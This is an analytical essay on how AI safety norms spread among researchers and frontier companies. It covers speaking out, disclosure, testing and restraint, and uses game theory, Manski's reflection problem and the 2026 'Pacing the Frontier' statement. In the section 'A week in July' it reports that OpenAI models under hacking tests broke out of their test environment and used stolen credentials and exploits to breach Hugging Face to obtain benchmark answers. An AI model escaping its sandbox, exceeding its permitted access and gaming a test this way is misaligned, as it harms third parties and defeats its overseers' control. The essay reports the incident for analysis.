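The case for putting catastrophe first rests on scale and irreversibility. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Engineers can fix a biased hiring system and courts can compensate its victims, but nobody can correct a mistake after extinction, so the work has to begin before the evidence is complete. *Mind the Gap!* adds the "scoping argument", an engineering complaint that a call for justice or inclusivity is often too vague for anyone to know how to change a model in response.

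The distraction argument is strongest where the resource is fixed, such as a parliament's time. It is weaker for a donor who would never have funded fairness research. The argument from scale depends on whether the 1% estimate is meaningful, because multiplying a guess by eight billion people can justify almost any priority. The available evidence cannot settle the dispute. This affects the speaking norm, because a researcher who warns about extinction may have colleagues who think the warning is irresponsible.

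The two communities also seldom work together. *Mind the Gap!* examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. Its separate figures for safety and ethics imply that about half would have done so if researchers had chosen co-authors regardless of field. 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two communities. A practice that researchers adopt only after several of their contacts have adopted it would spread slowly between them. Research topics overlap more than collaborations do, since 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields.

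### What the two literatures share

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. Some subjects appeared almost entirely in one group. Ethics papers covered algorithmic workplace surveillance and ways to contest automated decisions, while safety papers covered AI systems that improve themselves or collude. Ethics researchers often involved the people a system affects, which safety researchers almost never did. Both groups studied seven of the same kinds of risk, though often with different aims.

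| Shared concern | Main interest in ethics papers | Main interest in safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Models that nobody can explain | Giving people explanations they can use | Monitoring and controlling the model |
| Misleading benchmarks | Fair outcomes | Robustness, misuse and loss of control |
| Weak governance | Liability and accountability | Reliability throughout a system's life |
| Opaque training data | Where the data came from and who owns it | How the data affects what a model can do |

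The texts have also become more alike over time, mainly because safety papers have come to resemble ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may have contributed by making all scientific prose sound similar. Another weakness is that one person assigned their categories from titles and abstracts alone.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend joint work on shared problems, which they call "critical bridging". They prefer it to the three other ways the sides now deal with each other: attacking, refusing to engage, and sharing a venue while talking past one another. The testing norm seems well suited to joint work. Ethics researchers have long audited systems for bias, safety researchers test them for dangerous abilities, and both need companies to grant access and publish results. Restraint is harder to share, because someone who thinks the catastrophe is speculative has little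 reason to give up work in order to prevent it.

### One word, several rules

"Safety" now covers most of the concerns on both sides. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from the engineering definition of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. They argue that the word has since spread to new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and extinction, and to milder harms, such as anxiety from using a chatbot. After the 2023 AI summit in Britain, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun".

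Fearnley and Habli support their argument with selected quotations rather than a count of how people used the word over time. Their starting point also comes from an older discipline, whereas someone who learned the phrase "AI safety" from Bostrom or Yudkowsky would see extinction as the original meaning and injustice as a later addition. Still, the range of current meanings is clear enough.

Researchers mean different things by "safety", which can make a norm look much stronger than it is. Suppose all 100 researchers in a survey agree that companies should test their models for safety before release. Forty are thinking of discrimination, 40 of weapons and loss of control, and 20 of users' mental health. A company that tests only for discrimination has done what only 40 of them wanted. Bicchieri defines a norm as a particular rule for a particular kind of situation, so these are three candidate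 norms with at most 40, 40 and 20 supporters.

A broad word can also help a coalition form, and Fearnley and Habli see benefits in considering many harms together. They suggest that companies write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Companies have to specify in these which harms they considered, so readers can see which rule they are following.

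### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have argued since 2025 for viewing AI as a normal technology. They mean this as a description, a forecast and a recommendation. Electricity was normal in their sense, although it transformed society. Factories gained little from it for nearly forty years, until owners redesigned their buildings and working methods around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to depend, in the same way, on how fast people and organisations change. They regard AI as a tool that people can control without drastic intervention.

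Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the view in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote in their first tests. They criticise both people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and people who want to protect existing institutions from any change. They prioritise resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, and call it the most neglected defence.

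This implies a different norm for responsible researchers, who would measure what AI does in hospitals and offices, strengthen the defences around it and help institutions adapt. Kapoor and colleagues grant that slowing down can provide valuable time, but they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so withholding one would achieve little by itself. A researcher who follows this norm could in good conscience decline to join a pause, and might think that a colleague who resigned in protest had left the useful work undone.

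Resilience works best against harms that leave society time to recover. A bank can improve its fraud checks after an attack, but an engineered pandemic could spread around the world before a vaccine was ready. How far the resilience norm conflicts with restraint therefore depends on how many fast-moving harms AI makes possible.

Researchers with very different forecasts can still support the same rules. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) compares the normal-technology view with *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Researchers on both sides agreed on transparency from developers, independent audits, and preventing AI from running critical systems on its own or improving itself unmonitored.

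### The open-weights letter

In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to the performance of the best American models, and anyone could download it. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), this prompted the letter led by Nvidia's chief executive. The companies published it on 24 July, four days before the staff statement on pacing. Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) reported 25 signatories on the first day, with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic absent. OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 companies by 2 August, but Anthropic was still not among them.

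Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) presents openness as a way to make AI safer. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'.

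Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic that the company had never sought a ban and that open models without dangerous abilities were a public good. He doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while defending against it would take years. He wanted mandatory testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, so that decisions would be based on evidence.

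Nvidia's and Anthropic's positions each suit the company's business. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, whereas Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Executives decide what a company signs, so its signature doesn't show what its engineers think.

The letter and the staff statement suggest two overlapping clusters of opinion. Most of the letter's signatories build products on AI models, invest in them or supply the equipment to run them, while the staff statement came from people at companies that train the most capable ones. Yet Google, OpenAI and Meta signed the letter, and their employees made up 583 of the first 1,134 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). EleutherAI signed the letter, and Leo Gao, one of its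 founders, signed the statement as an OpenAI employee.

A researcher can consistently want open models now and a way to slow frontier development later. These aims conflict once the strongest models are open, because no agreement among companies can slow the development of a model that anyone can download and improve.

### Why one figure for the field misleads

A norm can be nearly universal in one group of researchers and rare in another, and the share of the whole field that follows it can fall even while it rises within each group. This could happen if a norm spread among both company staff and academics while the number of academics, who followed it less often, quadrupled.

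| | Company staff who follow it | Academics who follow it | Whole field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,600 of 2,000 (80%) | 400 of 4,000 (10%) | 33% |
| After | 1,700 of 2,000 (85%) | 2,400 of 16,000 (15%) | 23% |

The number of people who follow the norm has doubled, and their share of each group has risen, but a survey of the whole field would show a decline in their overall share. The overall figure would also not reflect what researchers in either group see around them, since almost all company staff follow the norm and hardly any academics do.

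More is known about academics than about any other group, because they make up most of the respondents to the large surveys. Those surveys show considerable concern about AI, but academics also have strong reasons to defend openness. Few universities can afford to train a frontier model, so their researchers need published weights to study how one works. A norm against releasing weights would hinder them more than it would hinder an engineer with access to her company's models.

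Much less is known about researchers in China. Few people in the Asia-Pacific region answered the 2022 survey of language researchers, and reviews of the literature have a similar gap. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list more than thirty organisations as sources of safety papers, and Tsinghua University is the only Chinese one.

Some senior Chinese scientists have publicly supported AI safety measures. In March 2024, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua joined Bengio, Hinton and others in calling for limits on AI that copies or improves itself without human approval. Two months later, the Beijing company Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments on testing. But famous professors may be no more typical of their field in China than Hinton is in the West, and leading Chinese companies routinely publish the weights of strong models. Nobody appears to have published a survey asking engineers at these companies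 what they think of releasing weights, or what they believe their colleagues think.

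## Where the tipping points lie

A norm can have a tipping point only if people respond to one another. If 1,000 engineers each sign a statement because of something they read in the news, no number of signatures would be enough to persuade others to sign. So before estimating the tipping points for safety norms, we need to ask how much researchers influence one another and how much they react separately to the same events.

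### Manski's mirror

In 1993, the economist Charles Manski showed why this question is so hard to answer by watching what people do. He compared the problem to seeing a man and his reflection move together. An observer who knew nothing about mirrors couldn't tell which was copying the other.

Manski separated several reasons why members of a group behave alike. Engineers at a company might speak out about AI because their colleagues do, and only this influence of behaviour on behaviour can produce a cascade. They might also speak out because of what their colleagues are like, for instance if a team includes security experts who explain the dangers privately but never say anything in public. Or they might have similar characters or face the same circumstances, such as a frightening accident at work.

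Suppose that the share of a company's engineers who speak out, m, has two sources. Events contribute c, and the example of those already speaking adds b × m. Then

m = c + b × m, so m = c / (1 − b)

Suppose nobody at one company influences anybody else, so b is 0, and an accident directly leads 20% of engineers to speak. At a second company, b is one half, and a milder accident directly leads 10% to speak, but influence among colleagues raises the share to 20%. An outsider who sees only the two shares can't tell the companies apart. Yet if a campaign directly persuaded another 5% at each, the share would rise to 25% at the first company and 30% at the second.

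Manski called this the reflection problem. Even the second company has no tipping point, because influence there only doubles the effect of events. Adoption continues by itself only where each new speaker brings in more than one other speaker on average.

### Friends who were already alike

The statisticians Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas showed in 2011 that checking whether people act after their friends do usually can't establish influence, because people choose friends who resemble them. In their example, if you jump off a bridge after your friend does, he may have inspired you, or you may have become friends because you both love thrills. You may also both have been escaping a collapse, like that of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940.

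Knowing who acted first doesn't help much in telling whether one engineer influenced another. Suppose engineers befriend only people who share their private level of fear about AI, and half of the pairs are fearful. Fearful engineers have a 10% chance of speaking out in any month, the others have a 1% chance, and nobody influences anybody. An engineer whose friend spoke last month still has a 9% chance of speaking this month, compared with 5% for one whose friend stayed silent, because a friend who speaks is probably fearful, which means the engineer probably is too.

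Researchers could remove this false impression of influence if they had measured everyone's fear beforehand, but they rarely have. The problem is especially serious in AI safety, where people often make friends through campus groups and mentoring programmes, then choose an employer partly for its attitude to risk.

### A week in July

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger model it had not released could hack. According to The Decoder, the models broke out of the test environment to solve a benchmark called ExploitGym and inferred that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, might have the answers. Nolan reports that they got into the site's systems with stolen credentials and further exploits.

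Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 21 July, OpenAI identified its own models as the source of the attack (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). The staff statement *Pacing the Frontier* came out on 28 July.

Several people said the incident had affected them. Sam Altman told an interviewer that it was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", and that OpenAI had paused training. Vie McCoy, an OpenAI employee who signed the statement, wrote that recent events had shown a need to put more resources into alignment (quoted by Mowshowitz). Peter Wildeford, who had talked to many signatories, also singled out the incident when explaining their worries.

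There are good reasons to think it was not the main cause. The signatories wrote about AI systems that automate AI research, not about models escaping a test. Anthropic had already asked in June for an option to slow or pause. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake. On launch day, only one of the 70 signatories who left comments on *Pacing the Frontier* named the attack on Hugging Face.

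Many more wrote about speed. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, said that models did more of his team's work every month. His colleague Alex Cloud had written his own code a year earlier and no longer did. These are shared experiences too, so they could lead many people to sign without influencing one another, but they built up over months. The comments are an imperfect guide, since some people may have thought the incident too obvious to mention, or too awkward if they worked at OpenAI. David Krueger, an AI researcher who runs the non-profit Evitable, told Nolan he guessed that many signatories felt a general unease with many causes.

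The differences between companies also suggest that employees weren't simply reacting to the news. OpenAI's employees had the most direct reason for alarm, yet they signed at about a third the rate of Anthropic's. This doesn't prove that Anthropic's staff influenced one another, because many of them were probably more worried before they joined.

Some employees also signed before their chief executive's name appeared. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* notes that Dario Amodei's name was missing when the list was first published and was added later that day. He may have waited to avoid pressuring his staff, or the organisers may not have involved him until the launch. But after the company's announcement in June, employees could already guess that he would approve.

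Influence and events can also work together. In the stalled group of 100 researchers described earlier, one person speaks and the next two are waiting for a second person to speak. If an alarming incident lowers every threshold by one, those two will join the first speaker, and everyone else will follow. Neither influence nor the incident would have added anyone alone, because the group was stalled before the incident, and even with lower thresholds each of the other 99 still needs to see somebody else speak. It therefore makes no sense to ask how many of the 99 each cause produced.

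The most likely explanation for what happened in July is similar. Worry about the speed of AI had grown for months, the incident made some people more willing to sign, and the organisers gave them a way to sign together. There is too little evidence to say how much each contributed.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The public list has no signing times, but the organisers' records may have them. Those records could narrow the possibilities a good deal if combined with information about who worked with whom.

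| Observation | If people influenced one another | If they reacted to the same news | If similar people had grouped together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of signing | Signatures spread through a team after a colleague signs | Signatures jump everywhere soon after 21 July | No particular order within a team |
| Contact between signatories | People with more contacts who signed early are likelier to sign, even among those with the same earlier views | Contacts make no difference | Contacts stop mattering once earlier views are taken into account |
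| Employers equally exposed to the news | Signing rises most where more people signed early | Signing rises by similar amounts | Companies differ by as much as they did before the news |

Google and Meta would make a better comparison than Anthropic and OpenAI, because both learned about the incident from outside. The five days between the two announcements could also help. If people began to sign in large numbers after 16 July but before the 21st, they were reacting to an attack by an unknown AI agent. If they waited until the 21st, it probably mattered more that the agent came from a leading company.

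Even complete records would leave some doubt about whether people influenced each other to sign, since people on the same team also hear the same rumours. Next time, the organisers could invite teams in a random order. If people signed before their own invitation arrived, and most of them were on teams that worked closely with those already invited, influence would be by far the best explanation.

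### Can restraint tip?

Even strong influence can't spread a norm if each person does better by breaking it whatever the others do. This is the main doubt about restraint. Suppose an AI company faces a single rival, each can restrain itself or race, and the company scores the outcomes like this:

| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company restrains | 4 | 0 |
| The company races | 3 | 2 |

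If the rival shows restraint with probability q, restraint is worth 4q on average and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or q + 2. Restraint is therefore better when q is above two thirds. Above that level of confidence, each company has reason to hold back, which gives the other more reason to do so, while below it each has reason to race. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

Now suppose a company that races alone could take most of the market, so racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 5q + 2(1 − q), or 3q + 2, and restraint would be better only if q were above 2, which is impossible because q is a probability. The company would race even if it were certain that its rival would not, and so would the rival. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which has no tipping point.

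In July, Axios called the companies' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma", arguing that AI may be safer if everyone slows down but any company that slows alone risks defeat. That description fits both games, since restraining alone scores 0 in each. The games differ in what a company would do if it were sure that its rivals would hold back. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* complained about the pressure not to slow down alone, which is also consistent with both games.

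Whether the companies are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma determines what campaigners can achieve. In the summer, protesters led by Michael Trazzi marched on the companies' headquarters to demand that each chief executive formally promise to pause if everyone else did. Such promises could be enough in an assurance game, because they would raise each company's confidence in the others, but in a prisoner's dilemma every company would gain by making the promise and then breaking it.

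### What a penalty does

A government could punish a company that races while its rival shows restraint. A penalty of 2 would reduce the value of racing alone from 5 to 3 and bring back the tipping point at two thirds. For a penalty P, restraint is better when q is above 2 / (1 + P).

| Penalty for racing alone | Confidence in the rival needed for restraint |
|---|---|
| 0 | No level is enough |
| 1 | No level is enough |
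| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 33% |

A company will also consider its chances of getting caught. If inspectors detect only half of all violations, a penalty of 2 deters only as much as a penalty of 1, and the tipping point disappears again. Detecting violations is therefore as important as punishing them. According to Nolan, the companies want government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time.

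The strongest case for the signatories' request is that a letter can change what companies expect of one another, but if they are in a prisoner's dilemma, somebody also has to change the payoffs. A government could even make a tipping point unnecessary. If a penalty lowered a company's payoff from racing by 2 whatever its rival did, racing would be worth 3q and restraint 4q, so restraint would be better whenever q, the chance that the rival restrains, was above zero. The company would then be obeying a law, and its compliance would be weak evidence that it accepted a norm.

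Others wanted the companies to begin without waiting for the federal government. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. Competition law is one obstacle, since an agreement among rivals to delay their products may look like collusion. Samuel Hammond, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, proposed an industry consortium with narrow exemptions from that law and the power to enforce coordinated delays. Without enforcement, a framework could work only in an assurance game, where each company prefers to slow down as long as the others do.

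Additional rivals make restraint harder. Suppose a company has three rivals who decide independently, and it scores 4 for restraint only if all three restrain. To be two-thirds sure that they all will, it needs to be about 87% sure of each. Astral Codex Ten describes a second, harder coordination problem between the United States and China. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the idea a "Cold War tactic". If each government is certain that the other will race, both are far below the two-thirds tipping point.

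### Irving's objection

Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Britain's AI Security Institute, denied in August that frontier AI companies were in a prisoner's dilemma. He argued that AI had become too dangerous for anyone at these companies to rationally do capabilities research, and that if one person or company stopped, others would find it easier to stop too.

The same game can show what would have to be true for him to be right. Go back to the prisoner's dilemma and suppose that a disaster would cost each company 20. The chance of one is zero if both restrain, 10% if one races and 15% if both do. Subtracting the expected cost gives new scores:

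| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company restrains | 4 | −2 |
| The company races | 3 | −1 |

Restraint is now better when q is above one half, so fear of a disaster can encourage restraint as a penalty would, provided that the companies believe in the danger. But a company that stops while its rival races still does worse than if it had raced too, because it gives up 2 and cuts the chance of disaster by only 5 percentage points, which is worth 1. Stopping alone would be better only if it cut the chance by more than 10 points.

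Irving and his critics disagree about the size of that cut. Astral Codex Ten estimates that removing any one company would slow AI by less than 10%, and expects that company's researchers, investors and computing power to move to rivals. On that view, stopping alone does little. Irving's claim that one company's example would make it easier for others to stop is more promising, because it concerns raising q. Nobody has tested it, since no leading company has stopped for long enough to see who would follow. Mowshowitz disagreed that unilateral stopping was already rational, but much less confidently than he had two weeks earlier.

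### A tenth and a quarter

In the naming-game experiment, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to change a convention, and published estimates of the critical mass mostly lie between 10% and 43%. About 10% of Anthropic's staff signed *Pacing the Frontier*, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and under 2% of Google DeepMind's, so only Anthropic reaches the bottom of that range. But signing is a poor measure of either support or commitment.

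Support is probably broader than the list of signatories suggests. Neither Altman nor Demis Hassabis was among the leading signatories. But ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the same day that the industry might have to pace development, and that Hassabis had recently called for an international standards body. Jacob Coxon, quoted by CTech, said that executives and senior researchers may sound measured in public but express more fear in private. This is one man's impression, and he was arguing that people should be alarmed, but he had worked at two of the companies.

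Signatures also overstate researchers' commitment to restraint. Dean Ball of OpenAI said most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. In the comments on *Pacing the Frontier*, Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that slowing down should mean moving effort into safety research without reducing the pace of research and development. Dylan Moore of OpenAI did not want America to slow down while its competitors advanced. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who put the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction at roughly 40%, signed the same text.

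Together, these two errors can be large. Suppose 150 of a company's 1,000 engineers sign a statement, and two more silently agree for each one who signs. Support is then 45%, well above a quarter. But if only one signatory in ten would turn down a project at some risk to her career, the committed minority is 1.5%. The number of signatures is compatible with both figures, so it can't show whether the company is close to a tipping point.

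### Four norms, two populations

The ranges below are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections, not statistical margins of error. Some of the true figures may well lie outside these ranges.

| Norm | Adoption among published researchers | Adoption at frontier companies | Where a tipping point may lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking | 1–10% have publicly warned of severe risks | Technical staff who have done so by name: 6–25% at Anthropic, 2–10% at OpenAI, 1–5% at Google DeepMind | 10–40% of a person's close colleagues |
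| Disclosure | 10–35% would describe harms without a rule | Reports accompany most major models; habits in individual papers unknown | 10–30% of reviewers |
| Testing | Most have no powerful model to test | Nearly all leading companies run tests; publication is less regular | Two or three leading companies |
| Restraint | Under 5% have declined work because of severe risks | Under 1% of technical staff have publicly refused work or resigned; no company has stopped for long | None without penalties, or 50–90% confidence in each rival |

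For the speaking norm, the figure for published researchers starts from the survey in which 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry and at most 12% named any closely related concern. Some of these researchers have surely never voiced their concern in public. The company figures are based on the signature shares, excluding anonymous signatories and assuming that technical staff signed more often than others. They come to about 12%, 4% and 2%, and each could easily be wrong by a factor of two. They are also generous, because mild statements are counted as warnings.

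The main obstacles to speaking out are possible damage to one's career and uncertainty about what colleagues would think. A junior engineer on a visa has so much to lose that the lower end of the laboratory range is probably too optimistic for her. If a company had passed its tipping point, new people would speak out in months without an incident or a letter to prompt them, fewer would ask for anonymity, and those who had spoken out would keep their jobs and influence. Anthropic's safety staff may already have passed theirs, given how openly some of them supported Coxon. There is much less reason to think that academics or engineers at Google DeepMind have.

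The obstacle to disclosure is that authors gain and lose almost nothing by it. The upper end of the estimate is one third, the share of NeurIPS papers that discussed their impact in 2021, when the section was optional. The lower end is below that because many of those discussions were thin. Practice may have changed since then.

Disclosing foreseeable harms may become the norm sooner through reviewers' objections than through authors' example. If 16% of reviewers object to papers that omit such harms, a paper that omits them has an even chance of drawing at least one objection from four reviewers. Many authors would then find it easier to discuss the harms than to risk an argument. Editors may not take a single objection seriously, however, so the share of reviewers needed could be far higher. The best sign that the norm had taken hold would be most authors still discussing harms after a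 conference stopped requiring it.

The testing norm is the most likely to have tipped, probably in May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments after three leading ones had already published frameworks. But two governments had asked for the signatures, so the reflection problem applies to companies as well. They may have followed one another or all accepted the same invitation. The estimate of two or three could also be off by one, which is a large error with so few leading companies.

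The remaining obstacles to testing are the delay it causes and disagreement about which models and releases the rules cover. Because some laws now require publication, the best evidence that the norm has reached a tipping point would be companies publishing full results where no law applies, or a new competitor doing so before anyone asks.

Restraint is the furthest from tipping, and the estimates for it are the least certain because nobody records declined projects. The under-1% figure covers only public acts. One percent of the roughly 26,000 people LinkedIn lists at the three companies would be about 260, far more than the known cases. People who quietly avoid some kinds of work could outnumber the known cases many times over. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, quoted by Mowshowitz, used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find and now half wishes they were harder. Many people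 who still look for such improvements may feel the same way.

The surveys of researchers showed that wanting everyone to slow down is far more common. The obstacle is the structure of the game. The 50–90% confidence range comes from made-up payoffs. A convincing sign of tipping would be one company holding back a model after a rival had released a comparable one, and other companies then holding back theirs without a government order.

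### Did momentum tip in July?

Axios reported in late July that momentum for a pause or a pacing mechanism had reached "a historic tipping point". If so, support should have kept spreading while depending less and less on outside events.

*Pacing the Frontier* gained 90 signatures in the day after its launch, but then took about four more days to gain another 100, going by the total of 1,324 that Willison gives for 2 August. A cascade normally speeds up before it slows down. The public count is weak evidence against one, however, because the organisers had collected most of the names in private, where outsiders could not have seen any acceleration.

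Public support from senior people kept growing. In early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026). On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow their rollout of more powerful tools. Two days later, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the heads of other large companies had joined him. OpenAI called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

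But outside events continued. In August it emerged that OpenAI's models had had access to what was in effect a shared message board during months of training. METR published a 91-page report on the Hugging Face attack, which according to Platformer set off a new debate about pacing within days. A much stronger OpenAI model followed, as did Coxon's resignation, which TechRadar links to the chief executives' sudden change of tone. Each new rise in support followed another such event, so nobody can tell whether support would have spread without them.

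Companies' conduct changed much less than their language. OpenAI paused some training after the attack, and in August it classified its Astra model as a "critical" risk under its own safety framework. It restricted access to the model, but Altman still meant to release it soon. That month Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, quoted their companies' earlier promises to stop if the danger became too great, and told them to keep their word. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that the company had also worked in several states to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits.

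OpenAI showed more serious restraint in the autumn when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. But the model had failed its safety tests, so the decision is better evidence for the testing norm than for a cascade of restraint, in which other companies would have held back because OpenAI did. In November the signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* were still accusing Anthropic and its rivals of racing. As of early December, the frontier companies do not appear to have announced any lasting halt to frontier development or agreed on a joint framework for slowing it.

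The claim in July was therefore wrong about restraint but may have been right about speech, at least at the top of a few companies. Astral Codex Ten argued at the time that the statement had made it common knowledge among employees that their executives approved of supporting a slowdown. That common knowledge makes it easier for employees to voice support, and it would be hard to undo. The signature counts don't show whether the statement has also made it easier for an engineer to criticise her own employer.
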